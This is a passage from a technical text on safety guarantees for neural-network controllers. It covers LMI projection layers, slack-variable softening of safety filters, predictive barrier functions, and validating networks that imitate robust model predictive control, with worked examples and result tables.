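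A safe region may also consist of several pieces, for example the space on either side of an obstacle. *ShardNet* (2026) describes a network that keeps the next state within a union of polyhedra for plants whose dynamics are linear in each of several regions. Its safety theorem assumes that some input can always keep the state in this union. The network enforces a certificate that the designer must find beforehand.

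### Projecting a proposed certificate

A network can also help with that task. For plants that change often, such as a robot that picks up different loads, Tang and colleagues train a network that takes the plant's matrices and proposes a gain and an invariant ellipsoid, expressed as the unknowns Y and Q. Their layer, LMI-Net, then moves the proposal toward the LMI's solution set. This projection acts on the certificate, and the resulting controller is an ordinary linear law, u = Kx.

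Projecting onto an LMI has no simple formula, so the layer splits the problem into two easier ones. The LMI can be written as F(y) ⪰ 0, where y lists the unknowns. With an extra matrix X, this becomes two conditions, that F(y) = X and that X is positive semidefinite. Replacing all negative eigenvalues with zero gives the nearest positive semidefinite matrix, and solving a linear equation gives the nearest pair (y, X) with F(y) = X. The layer alternates between these steps using Douglas–Rachford splitting, which also keeps the result close to the network's proposal.

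The number of iterations matters, as the earlier 2-by-2 matrix shows. It has ones on the diagonal and y in the other two places, and requires −1 ≤ y ≤ 1. Suppose the proposal is y = 1.5 and a simpler scheme only alternates between the two steps. Removing the negative eigenvalue gives a matrix whose entries are all 1.25, and the nearest matrix with ones on its diagonal has y = 1.25. The next rounds give 1.125 and 1.0625. Each round halves the error, so y never reaches 1 in a finite number of rounds. Tang and colleagues likewise prove that their scheme converges to a valid certificate in the limit, but this doesn't establish whether the result is valid when the program stops.

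The projection layer was tested on plants with two states and one input. The unfamiliar plants were more unstable than those used in training. The comparison network had the same structure but no projection layer, and it received a penalty for violations during training. A violation means that the proposed gain and ellipsoid fail the LMI.

| Method | Violations, familiar plants | Violations, unfamiliar plants | Unstable loops, unfamiliar plants |
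| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty only | 46.6% | 79.2% | 56.7% |
| 500 iterations | 3.2% | 14.6% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 iterations | 1.2% | 9.0% | 0% |
| 2,000 iterations | 0.6% | 5.6% | 0% |
| 3,000 iterations | 0% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 4,000 iterations | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Numerical solver | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 1,000 iterations, all loops were stable on the unfamiliar plants, but 9% of the certificates were still invalid, so for those plants the ellipsoid did not guarantee a bound on the state under disturbances. On an easier task, where the plant was already stable and the network proposed only the ellipsoid, 4,000 iterations removed all violations, even for plants with much larger disturbances than in training.

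A designer can handle the remaining failures by computing the eigenvalues of F(y) after the last iteration to check whether the certificate is valid, and calling the numerical solver if it is not. On the unfamiliar plants, 4,000 iterations took 2.6 milliseconds per plant and the solver took 5.1. Using the solver for the 3.4% of plants where the iterations failed would raise the average to about 2.8 milliseconds, excluding the check, and every accepted certificate would be valid.

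The speed advantage is modest for plants this small, where Q and Y contain only five unknowns. Tang and colleagues leave larger plants to future work. They also assume that the matrices supplied to the network are exact, and their LMI does not limit the state or the input. A controller for a real actuator would need the additional LMIs from the previous section, which the layer could in principle handle as further blocks of F(y).

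## What happens when limits are relaxed with slack variables?

A one-step projection needs at least one safe action at the current state. Such an action exists if the state is in a robust invariant set S and the disturbance stays in W. Either condition can fail on a running machine, and the filter then has no safe action to return.

### When no input is safe

Suppose the disturbance in the running example can be as large as 0.9 instead of 0.1:

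x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.9, |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 1.

At x = 1, even the best input, u = −1, allows a next state of 1.2 − 1 + 0.9 = 1.1, so the safe action set is empty. A solver would report that the problem is infeasible, but the actuator still needs a command.

A better controller would not help if the disturbance bound d exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83, because no invariant interval exists, by the same calculation as for the weaker actuator. With d = 0.9, even a start at zero is unsafe. Setting u = 0 keeps the next state within 0.9 of zero, but the worst disturbance can take the state to 0.9 and then, despite the strongest correction, to 0.98. No safe input exists once the state is above 0.917.

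Infeasibility can also occur with a sensible W. A gust stronger than any in W may push the state out of S, or an online update may enlarge W when the state is already close to a limit. The designer may also have no invariant set, which is common when the plant model is itself a neural network.

A constraint slack keeps the problem solvable. For a proposed input û and a disturbance bound d, the softened filter solves

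minimize (u − û)² + Mε subject to |1.2x + u| + d ≤ 1 + ε, |u| ≤ 1 and ε ≥ 0.

M sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. Any allowed input satisfies the constraints if ε is large enough, so a solution exists at every state. At x = 1 with d = 0.9, the smallest possible slack is 0.1, at u = −1. The actuator limit remains a hard constraint because the motor cannot physically exceed it. Unlike the slack matrices used to compute a gain, ε changes the controller's guarantee.

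If ε = 0, the next state is within the limits for every disturbance in W. The same argument applies at every later step if the limits describe a robust invariant set, but the proof covers only one step if they are just the plant's own limits.

A positive ε means that some disturbance in W could take the state past its limit by up to ε, though this may not happen. At x = 1 with u = −1, the state exceeds 1 only if w is above 0.8, which has a probability of about 6% if w is uniform on [−0.9, 0.9]. The bound applies to only one step. If the state reaches 1.1, the next step needs a slack of at least 0.22.

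### How large must the penalty be?

Slack is meant for states where no safe input exists, but a softened filter may also use it where one does. In the earlier example with |w| ≤ 0.1, the network proposes +0.2 at x = 1 and the hard filter applies −0.3, the nearest safe input. The softened filter can instead stay closer to the proposal and pay for the violation. For inputs above −0.3 the slack is u + 0.3, so the filter minimizes

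(u − 0.2)² + M(u + 0.3).

The minimum is at u = 0.2 − M/2 when this is above −0.3. With M = 0.4, the filter applies u = 0, and the next state can reach 1.3 even though a safe input was available. With M = 1 or more, the filter applies u = −0.3 and the slack is exactly zero.

A penalty with this property is called exact. Once its weight exceeds a finite threshold, the softened problem has the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution. The threshold is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the objective improves as the limit is loosened slightly. In the example, loosening the limit by a small amount δ reduces the squared correction from 0.5² to (0.5 − δ)², a rate of 1 at δ = 0, so the threshold is 1.

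Squaring the slack makes the penalty inexact. If the penalty is Mε², the best slack is 0.5/(1 + M), which is 0.25 for M = 1, 0.05 for M = 9 and 0.005 for M = 99. It never reaches zero at any finite M, because squaring makes the penalty on a very small violation negligible. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, state the general rule that a linear penalty may be exact at a sufficiently large finite weight, while a quadratic one is generally exact only as the weight tends to infinity.

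The threshold also depends on the state and the network's output. If that output always lies between −1 and 1, a penalty weight of 2.6 is enough for every state in [−1, 1]. If a faulty network outputs 5, the threshold at x = 1 rises to 10.6. A weight tuned on ordinary outputs may therefore be too low for extreme ones, when the filter matters most.

If the slack penalty is too small, the state can violate its limit and keep growing until no allowed input can bring it back. With M = 0.4 and a network that keeps proposing 0.2, the filter applies u = 0 at every state from 1 upward. Even with no disturbance, the state then grows by a fifth at each step, from 1 to 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73, and passes 5 at the ninth step. Beyond 5, even the strongest input cannot reduce the state, because at 5 that input only holds it in place (1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5).

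Designers can avoid choosing this penalty weight by solving two problems in sequence. The first finds the smallest slack for which a solution exists. The second fixes the slack at that value and finds the input closest to the network's proposal. The filter therefore never uses extra slack to stay closer to that proposal.

### Planning a backup trajectory

A predictive safety filter relies on a small certified region, as the method of Yun and colleagues does, and checks whether the plant could still reach that region after the network's next action. This avoids computing the large invariant set that a one-step filter needs.

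Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced the method to make any reinforcement-learning algorithm safe without changing the algorithm. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It measures the state and receives the network's proposed input.
2. It searches for a sequence of N inputs that keeps the predicted states within their limits and ends in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the limits from then on.
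3. Among all such sequences, it selects one whose first input is as close as possible to the proposal.
4. It applies that first input, and plans again at the next step.

In the running example with |w| ≤ 0.1, suppose the designer has certified only the interval [−0.5, 0.5], under u = −0.7x, and the filter plans two steps. At x = 1 the network proposes 0.2. The filter changes this to −0.3, which puts the next state between 0.8 and 1. The planned second input, −1, then brings the state to between −0.14 and 0.3, inside the certified interval. With planning, the filter chooses the same first input as the projection onto [−1, 1] did, but the designer doesn't have to establish that [−1, 1] is invariant.

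The plan must leave room for disturbances, a practice called constraint tightening. In the example, the undisturbed prediction must stay within 0.9 after one step, because a disturbance can add 0.1. After two steps, the true state can deviate from the prediction by up to 1.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.22, so the prediction must lie within 0.28 to keep the true state in [−0.5, 0.5].

The terminal controller must respect the limits but need not keep the state in the terminal set at every step, so a plan may exist at one step but no full-length plan at the next. Wabersich and Zeilinger handle this without slack. The last successful plan still leads to the terminal set, so the filter plans again with a horizon one step shorter. It keeps shortening the horizon until a full-length plan exists again or the terminal controller takes over.

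The guarantee is probabilistic because it relies on plant parameters estimated from data. The plan may enter regions where the model is uncertain only if the uncertainty there is within the allowance for that step.

The old plan is a valid fallback only while the disturbances stay within the range that the tightening allows for. If a disturbance exceeds this range, the state may leave the region that the old plan covers, and there may be no feasible new plan either. Later versions of the filter therefore add slack to the planned state limits and penalize its use.

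### A filter for neural-network dynamics

Planning is harder if the model of the plant is also a network, because the search then involves thousands of nonlinear units. In 2023 Chen, Chee and colleagues, in *Safety Filter Design for Neural Network Systems via Convex Optimization*, replaced the network in each plan with a linear model and a bound on its error. Their plant is

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + f(x, u) + w,

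where f is a trained network and each entry of w is at most a known size. The disturbance w has to cover the difference between the network and the real plant.

The filter first simulates the model under the unprotected controller to get a reference trajectory. It then draws a box, called a trust region, around each point of the trajectory. For each output, a network verification tool computes two linear functions, one that stays below the network throughout the box and one that stays above it. The filter adds the average of the two functions to the linear model and treats half the gap between them as a bounded error.

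The error in approximating a single ReLU unit by a linear function depends on the size of the box. For |z| ≤ r, ReLU(z) lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5r. The average of these bounds, 0.5z + 0.25r, differs from ReLU(z) by at most 0.25r, so halving the width of the box halves the maximum error. If the box lies entirely on one side of zero, the unit is exactly linear there and there is no error. The bounds become loose for a deep network or a large box.

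The filter must now plan for an uncertain linear model. Planning a fixed sequence of inputs is too conservative because it lets disturbances accumulate. In the running example, the possible deviation from the plan is 0.1, 0.22 and 0.364 after one, two and three steps. With feedback of −0.7 times the deviation, these values become 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175. The filter should therefore choose the feedback gain along with the plan, but this makes the problem non-convex because the deviation after several steps contains powers of the gain.

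System level synthesis removes these powers by optimizing the effects of each disturbance instead of the gain. Under the feedback −0.7, a unit disturbance changes the next three states by 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the two inputs after it by −0.7 and −0.35. If these numbers are the unknowns, the plant imposes only linear equations on them, such as 0.5 = 1.2 × 1 − 0.7 and 0.25 = 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.35. The solver finds the best effects, and the feedback gains are then computed from them. With several states, the numbers become matrices, but the equations stay linear.

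Chen and colleagues then tighten the limits according to these effects and add slack to the state limits, the input limits and the trust regions, with a large linear penalty on the slack. The result is a quadratic program that always has a solution, and its size does not depend on the size of the network. If any slack is positive, the filter moves the reference trajectory, enlarges the boxes and solves the program again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The filter then uses the plan with the smallest maximum slack.

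If all slacks are zero, the model stays within its limits for the next T steps under the planned feedback, for every disturbance within the bound. Zero slack on the state limits alone is not enough. If the plan leaves a trust region, the linear bounds no longer apply to the network, and the predicted states may be wrong. With positive slack on an input limit, the plan may require a force that the actuator cannot deliver.

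The certificate covers only T steps because the method has no invariant terminal set, so a certificate at one step does not ensure that the filter will find another at the next. Chen and colleagues leave constructing such a set for network models to future work.

The filter was tested on a network model of a pendulum, with three hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. The unprotected controller planned with the network and respected the torque limit, but ignored the state limits. A second version added a penalty for state violations to the planner's cost function. The tests covered four two-second tasks at two noise levels. The table gives the share of time points at which the state violated a limit, as a range over the four tasks.

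| Controller | Noise up to 0.05 | Noise up to 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected | 12.2–22.0% | 14.6–26.8% |
| With penalty in the planner | 4.9–12.2% | 2.4–9.8% |
| Either controller with filter | 0% | 0% |

In one task examined in detail, the filter sometimes failed to certify a safe trajectory. The slack comes from a chain of upper bounds, so a positive value may reflect a loose bound instead of a real danger. The penalized planner also made the filter faster, because its trajectories were closer to the safe region and needed fewer rounds of correction. These results concern a network with added noise and do not establish that the network matches a real pendulum to within the assumed bound.

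### When shrinking slack proves recovery

A positive slack would be less worrying if it were guaranteed to return to zero. Softening the constraints does not ensure this by itself, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) points out. The paper gives a two-stage filter for which the return to zero can be proved.

The first stage plans N steps ahead and minimizes a weighted sum of the slacks. The second stage keeps these slacks and finds the plan whose first input is closest to the network's proposal. Where the hard filter has a solution, the minimum slack is zero, and the two-stage filter applies the same input as the hard one. Elsewhere, the minimum slack measures how far the state is from the region where the hard filter has a solution.

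This minimum is a control barrier function of the state. In the convention used here, it is at most zero on a safe set. Some allowed input can always keep the state in that set, or make the function decrease if the state is outside. Control barrier functions are hard to design by hand for plants with many states, but here solving the planning problem gives the function's value.

A small example uses the scalar plant without disturbances and a filter that plans two steps ahead. The limits are 1 for the current state, 0.95 for the next and 0.5 for the last, and slack on the last limit is weighted ten times as heavily as slack on the others. The state starts at 2 after a gust, and the network's proposed input is always 0.2.

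| Current state | Planned states with least slack | Weighted slack | Input applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.4, 0.68 | 1 + 0.45 + 10 × 0.18 = 3.25 | −1 |
| 1.4 | 0.95, 0.14 | 0.4 | −0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.95, 0.14 | 0 | −0.19 |

At x = 2, the filter must use the actuator's full strength, so the network has no influence. At x = 1.4, several inputs achieve the same minimum slack, and the filter applies the one closest to 0.2. At x = 0.95, the slack is zero and the ordinary hard filter applies again.

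The proof compares each plan with the one made a step later. The filter can reuse the old plan, shifted by one step, and add one input at the end. Because the limits tighten along the plan, a state that was two steps away and is now one step away has a looser limit, so any slack on it shrinks. If the limits didn't tighten this way, a violation could stay the same size in every new plan. The large weight on the last slack ensures that the reduction in that slack outweighs any slack the added step needs.

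The result in *Predictive control barrier functions* relies on several assumptions. The designer must supply a barrier function for the terminal set, and some input must be able to decrease that function in a region around the set. In the example, |x| − 0.5 meets this requirement for |x| < 5. At x = 5, full correction only holds the state in place, and at x = 6 the state rises to 6.2 even with full correction. The optimization still returns an answer at x = 6, but the slack grows from step to step.

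The theorem also assumes an exact model and no further disturbances during the recovery. If a disturbance of 0.9 persists, the state in the running example goes from 1 to 1.1, 1.22 and 1.36 under the strongest correction. The slack grows even though it is as small as possible at each step.

In a later paper with the same main title, *Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler formulation with weaker assumptions. The optimal value of their planning problem is also a barrier function, and they prove invariance and safety without imposing explicit stability conditions. Another development is to train a network in advance to approximate the barrier function. A filter can then check a proposed input with one network evaluation instead of planning, but the guarantee holds only if the approximation has no error.

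### Do soft constraints abandon safety?

A safety engineer might object that a limit is no longer a limit if it can be violated for a penalty. A filter with hard limits either proves that the next action is safe or reports failure. With slack variables, the filter always returns an input, which can be mistaken for success even when a limit is violated.

The effect of adding slack variables depends on whether a safe action exists. If one does, a softened filter with an exact penalty or two stages applies the same input as the hard filter, so the safety guarantee is kept. If none exists, neither filter can guarantee safety. The hard filter then returns no input, and the machine falls back on a preset default, such as zero input. In the example at x = 2, zero input would take the state to 2.4, while the softened filter brings it to 1.4.

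This reply is convincing for filters that meet its condition, but many softened controllers do not meet it. A quadratic penalty always permits some avoidable violation, and a linear penalty does so when its weight is below the threshold. Chen and colleagues set their weights to "large numbers", which is common practice but does not prove that the penalty is exact for every state and proposal.

The objection also applies when the slack for several limits is added into one penalty. Suppose one plan exceeds a motor's temperature limit by 3 °C and another enters a worker's protected zone by 1 cm. If the penalty per unit of slack is the same for both limits, the optimization selects the second plan. The designer has to rank the limits, or soften only those that the machine can briefly exceed without harm.

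In either case, the software should record the slack at every step and treat a positive value as a loss of the certificate. An operator or a backup system can then respond, for instance by slowing the machine. If the software discards the slack and passes on only the input, the engineer's complaint is justified.

### Slack as remaining margin

Slack variables can also have the opposite meaning. In the method ATACOM, described by Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, a slack measures how much room is left before the limit. They write a limit k(s) ≤ 0 on the state s as an equation,

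k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0.

For the limit x ≤ 1, the slack is μ = 1 − x. It is 0.3 at x = 0.7 and zero at the limit. A large μ is therefore desirable, unlike a large ε.

The pairs (s, μ) that satisfy the equation form a smooth surface called the constraint manifold. For x ≤ 1, it is the half-line x + μ = 1 with μ ≥ 0. The limit holds as long as the pair stays on this surface. The network therefore outputs a direction along the surface, which ATACOM converts into an input for the robot. ATACOM also adds a term that cancels the plant's own motion toward the limit, and another that pulls the pair back if it leaves the surface.

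The method makes the slack variable μ change more slowly as it approaches zero by imposing μ̇ = α(μ)v, where v is an artificial input and α(0) = 0. For a robot with directly controlled speed and one limit, the share of the network's action that reaches the motor is α/√(1 + α²). With α = 10μ, this share is 99.5% at μ = 1, 71% at μ = 0.1 and 10% at μ = 0.01. The network can therefore explore at random without a solver correcting each action.

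Liu and colleagues prove that the controller is safe if the model is exact and some input can always keep the state and slack variables on the surface. The state must not touch more limits at once than there are inputs. With disturbances, the violation settles below about ηω/λ, where ω is the maximum size of the disturbance, η is the maximum slope of the constraint and λ is the strength of the pull toward the surface. For η = 1, ω = 0.1 and λ = 10, this bound is 0.01. The theorem therefore permits small violations, although a designer who knows ω could subtract the bound from the limit in advance.

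Simulations showed where the assumptions fail. With ten obstacles moving in fixed patterns at up to 1.5 times the robot's speed, the robot reached its target without a collision in 87% of runs when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities. It did so in 24% of runs when the controller treated the obstacles as stationary at each step. In simulated air hockey, overestimating the robot's maximum speed led to more violations than underestimating it, because the robot could not follow its commands. With the correct model, 0.1% of episodes still contained a violation, mainly because the controller updated only 50 times a second and the robot did not track its commands perfectly.

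A real robot arm then learned to play air hockey. A policy that scored in 87% of attempts in simulation scored in only 12% on the real table. After 3,000 further episodes on the robot, which took about 24 hours, it scored in 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner. The largest violation measured in the evaluations stayed close to zero. The conventional planner hit the puck harder, at 1.23 meters per second against 0.97. The trial shows that a robot can learn on real hardware with this protection, but the result applies to one arm and one task.

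### Slack variables that a network learns

Once a network satisfies a condition at a training point, the training penalty there is zero and no longer influences the weights, so the rest of the training objective can push the network back into violation. Wiedemann and colleagues observed this drift repeatedly, both with penalties and with methods that adjust Lagrange multipliers during training. A penalty in an online filter does not have this weakness.

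One remedy is to train a second network, s, alongside the main one, with an output that is always positive. If the main network must satisfy C(x) ≥ 0 everywhere, for instance because C is the slope of a function that must never decrease, this method adds the mean of ½(C(x) − s(x))² to the training objective. The second network adapts to the shape of C, but its output cannot fall below zero, so the added term pushes C toward positive values. Because s never matches C perfectly, the term continues to affect C after the violations have disappeared.

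In a test with one input variable, the main network had to learn an increasing function from noisy data. With the neural slack variable, all 100 runs had no violations on a grid of 10,000 points, compared with two runs for an ordinary penalty and 73 for the best multiplier method. The slack variable was slightly less accurate than the penalty, with a mean error of 0.096 against 0.092. A network that can only represent increasing functions also had no violations, and its error was 0.085.

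The method became less reliable with more input variables because the training points became too sparse to cover the region. When the network had to learn a convex function, all runs with two variables succeeded, some with three had violations, and all with four or five had them. But the number of variables alone does not determine whether the method works, since it also left no measured violations in a finance application with 34 variables, most of which described the type of price surface.

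Wiedemann and colleagues also trained a barrier certificate for a two-state system, their closest test to control. Training with slack variables succeeded only when the slack network used sine functions and had 8, 16 or 32 units per layer. Smaller and larger networks failed, as did every network with another common activation function. An ordinary penalty solved the same problem within about 2,000 training steps. There was no data to fit, so nothing pushed the certificate back into violation once it met the conditions. For both methods, success means only that the certificate met the conditions at the grid points, so violations could still exist between them.

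## Can a network replace a robust controller and keep its guarantees?

A filter has to compute a projection or a backup plan at every step. A designer can avoid this work by training the network to imitate a robust controller so closely that the proof for that controller also covers the network. The network then runs alone. (A network trained without such a reference needs other methods, which the next section covers.)

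### The approximation error as a disturbance

Suppose a network imitates u = −0.7x in the running example, and its output differs from −0.7x by an error e. The plant then follows

x⁺ = 0.5x + e + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and |e| ≤ ε.

The network's error acts on the plant exactly as the disturbance w does. In the first section, a network that stayed within 0.3 of −0.7x met both limits. The input limit determines the 0.3 bound, because with an error of up to ε the input can be as large as 0.7 + ε. The state limit alone would allow ε = 0.4.

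The designer can choose the reference controller to allow a larger error. With u = −0.65x, both limits allow an error of 0.35. Clipping the network's output to [−1, 1] ensures that the input limit holds, and it never increases the error because the reference input always lies in that range. With clipping and u = −0.7x, the allowed error rises to 0.4.

Many reference controllers use the actuator's full range in some states. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that there, even an arbitrarily small error can push the input past its limit. The paper therefore trains the network on reference inputs projected onto a slightly smaller set. It also bounds how large a network must be to reach the required accuracy, but leaves open how to train a network to that accuracy.

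Accurate control can require a much smaller error ε than safety does. With ε = 0.3, the residual radius grows from 0.2 to (0.1 + 0.3)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the state may vary over most of its range even though the controller meets the limits. With ε = 0.01, the radius is 0.22.

### What the reference planner must provide

The network usually imitates model predictive control (MPC), which may be too slow for the machine. A controller such as −0.7x takes only one multiplication, so it doesn't need a network to replace it. The designer needs a robust version of MPC that keeps its guarantee when the plant receives a slightly wrong input.

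The first step is to convert the error in the control input into a state disturbance. This requires a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much a function's output changes per unit change in its input. If L_u bounds the plant's response to the control input in this way, an input error of ε moves the next state by at most L_uε. A second constant, L_x, bounds the response to a change in the current state. In the running example, L_u = 1 and L_x = 1.2.

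Let d be the largest displacement in one step, from the network's error and w together. After n steps, the true state can differ from the planned one by up to

d(1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_xⁿ⁻¹).

The planner tightens its state limits by this amount and ends each plan in a terminal set, as the predictive filters in the previous section do.

Suppose the network may err by up to 0.1, so d = 0.2, and the planner looks two steps ahead. It keeps its inputs within 0.9, the next state within 0.8 and the final state within 0.5, and the terminal controller is −0.7x. At x = 1, one valid plan applies −0.4 and then −0.46, with predicted states of 0.8 and 0.5. In the worst case, the next state is 1 rather than the predicted 0.8, which is still within the limit. Applying the old plan's second input, −0.46, then leads to 0.74, and the terminal controller's input of −0.52 leads to 0.37. These states and inputs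 satisfy the tightened limits, so the planner again has a solution.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, prove recursive feasibility in the same way for nonlinear plants with no disturbance other than the network's error:

1. Drop the first input of the old plan, keep the others, and add the terminal controller's input at the end.
2. The initial displacement d grows to at most L_xⁱd after i more steps. Each state limit in the plan is stricter than the one before it by at least this amount. Every planned state has moved one place forward, to a looser limit, and still meets it after the displacement.
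3. The old final state may now lie slightly outside the terminal set, but the terminal controller brings it back in one step.

Although the network never solves the planning problem, the proof requires a solution to exist at every state the machine visits. Without one, there is no reference input to compare with the network's output.

Longer plans require tighter constraints because deviations accumulate. With the terminal controller −0.7x, the two-step planner tolerates a network error of up to 0.19, and a five-step planner tolerates about 0.005. With six steps, the disturbance w is too large even without network error.

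Planning with corrective feedback limits this growth, as in Chen and colleagues' filter. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) applies this idea to nonlinear plants. Its planner also computes the possible deviation along each plan, so it can avoid regions where the model is very uncertain.

### Testing the error bound on sampled trajectories

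The method goes back to *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018), which combined a robust planner with a neural network and a statistical test. Its example is a simulated chemical reactor with two states, temperature and concentration. The controller holds the reactor at an unstable operating point by adjusting the coolant flow. The design allows an error of 0.0051 in the flow, about a quarter of a percent of its range.

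The planner looks 180 steps ahead. Its constraint-tightening formula assumes corrective feedback and shrinks the limits by about 27% at the end of the plan. An older method based on Lipschitz constants would have required the network's error to be at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve.

Hertneck and colleagues solved the planning problem at 1.6 million states and trained a small network on the results. They then had to check the network's largest error, since a few errors can be large even when the average is low. They simulated the reactor with the network controlling it, from random starting states until it reached the terminal set, and compared the network's output with the planner's at every step. A trajectory passed if the error never exceeded 0.0051.

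Testing whole trajectories matters because even rare failures at single states add up over a long run. In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) similarly note that their statistical bound may fail at some states, so it does not by itself prove that the loop stays in its safe set.

Of 34,980 trajectories, 99.87% passed, so about 45 failed. Hoeffding's inequality turns this share into a bound on the true one. For N independent trials, with confidence at least 1 − δ,

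true share ≥ observed share − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

With δ = 0.01, the subtracted term is √(5.298/69,960) = 0.0087, which gives a lower bound of 0.9987 − 0.0087 = 0.990. So, with 99% confidence, the network stays within the error bound and the reactor stays within its limits from at least 99% of starting states. The procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer. A later section describes a trial on a real robot arm.

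As with the learned disturbance sets, the confidence level accounts only for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. The other 99% figure is the share of starting states from which the whole run is safe. The remaining 1% may include unsafe starts that nobody has identified, so this guarantee is weaker than one for every start in a set S. The guarantee also covers only one disturbance, the network's own error. A real disturbance could push the reactor into states that the simulated trajectories never visited.

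The validation rule also has a statistical weakness. If the network fails the test, the designer may add trajectories and test again, but Hoeffding's inequality holds for a sample size fixed in advance, and each retest gives a bad network another chance to pass. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing a fresh sample after the first success and accepting the network only if it passes again.

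### Should one test the error or the limits?

Hoeffding's inequality needs many samples because it does not use the fact that failures are rare. Even if every sampled trajectory passes, it takes 26,492 samples to prove with 99% confidence that at least 99% of trajectories pass. An exact calculation for the case of no failures needs only 459, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just below 0.01.

Yu and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which takes the observed variance into account. They tested a network on a two-state plant with an allowed error of 0.00026 for an input that ranges from −2 to 2. Of 100,000 trajectories, 90.95% passed. With 99.999% confidence, the empirical Bernstein inequality gives a lower bound of 90.47% on the pass rate, compared with 90.17% from Hoeffding's inequality, so the gain is small at this sample size.

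In 500,000 further simulations, every run converged and none violated a limit, even though roughly one run in ten breaks the error bound. This implies, with 99% confidence, that fewer than one start in 100,000 leads to a violation in this simulation. That conclusion is far stronger than the 90% derived from the error bound, and it requires neither an error bound nor a tightened planner.

A designer who accepts a probabilistic guarantee over starting states may therefore do better to test the limits directly. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, developed a test for general performance measures of this kind. The error bound is more useful if the designer can prove it for every state, because the guarantee then covers every permitted starting state.

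### Proving the bound between training points

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen attempt such a proof in their 2026 paper. If neither the planner's input nor the network's output can change quickly with the state, the error at any state must be close to the error at the nearest training point.

Write κ(x) for the planner's input and π(x) for the network's output, with Lipschitz constants L_MPC and L_NN. Let ε_D be the largest error at any training point. For a state x and a training point x*,

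κ(x) − π(x) = [κ(x) − κ(x*)] + [κ(x*) − π(x*)] + [π(x*) − π(x)].

The first bracket is at most L_MPC‖x − x*‖ in size, the second at most ε_D, and the third at most L_NN‖x − x*‖. The error at x is therefore at most (L_MPC + L_NN)‖x − x*‖ + ε_D. This is within the allowed ε if the distance from x to x* is at most

δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

If every state has a training point within this coverage radius δ, the error bound holds everywhere.

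For the controller −0.7x, suppose the network's slope is at most 1, its training error is at most 0.05, and the allowed error is 0.3. Then δ = 0.25/1.7 = 0.147, and seven evenly spaced points are enough to cover [−1, 1]. The faulty network from the first section, which outputs 0 at x = 0.9, could not meet these conditions, because with a slope of at most 1 it would still output almost 0 at the nearest training point, 0.857, where the controller outputs −0.6.

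Alsmeier and colleagues applied the method to a simulated reactor with four concentrations as its state and a feed concentration as its input. They allowed an error of 0.05, a tenth of the input range, and set ε_D = 0.01, L_MPC = 3.1531 and L_NN = 3.5. These values give a coverage radius of 0.04/6.6531 = 0.0060, while each concentration may vary by 0.4. Covering the feasible region took 6,417,883 training points.

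To keep the network's slope below 3.5, they used the product of the weight matrices' norms as an upper bound and scaled the weights down whenever it became too large. The largest training error was 0.0014. They then ran the reactor from 100 new starting states with a small added disturbance, which took 16,000 network evaluations. The runs violated no limits, and the largest error was 0.00086, about a sixtieth of the allowed value.

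### Which parts of the proof rest on estimates?

The bound on the network's slope is rigorous, but Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L_MPC as the steepest slope they found at 10,000 sampled states. The true constant could be larger if the slope is steeper somewhere between the samples. Their training error is low enough (ε_D = 0.0014) that the error bound of 0.05 would still hold if L_MPC were as large as 4.6, 45% above the estimate.

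The planner's feasible set is also an estimate, computed on a grid with 21 values for each concentration. The grid points are 0.02 apart, more than three times the coverage radius, so the exact boundary of the certified region is uncertain. The plant's Lipschitz constants, which determine the tightening, are numerical estimates as well.

The planner may also lack a Lipschitz constant in some places. The control input it computes can have a kink where a limit becomes active, or jump where two different plans have equal cost. Because of these states, the guarantee holds only almost surely, and the theorem assumes they have zero total volume. The theorem also requires the nearby training point to lie in the same smooth region as the state. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense coverage alone does not ensure this.

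The almost-sure argument does not help with large jumps. Suppose the planner steers around an obstacle with an input of −1 on one side of a line and +1 on the other. A continuous network gives nearly the same output just on either side of the line, so its error is at least about 1 on one side. A continuous network can stay within ε of the planner on both sides of a jump only if the jump is at most 2ε. The theorem's conditions therefore exclude larger jumps, even if the state never lands exactly on one.

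Kernel interpolation, an alternative to a network, builds a function that passes exactly through the sampled inputs and has an error bound between them. In *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) used it on the reactor from Hertneck and colleagues' example. The offline computation took nine hours instead of 500, and evaluating the resulting function took less than 50 microseconds.

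Their bound depends on a measure of the planner's complexity, and no finite sample can establish an upper limit on that measure. They therefore extrapolate it from the data and warn that this heuristic may sometimes fail. Both deterministic methods thus rely on a property of the planner estimated from samples. The statistical test doesn't need such a property, but it gives no guarantee for individual starting states.

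### The cost in data and operating range

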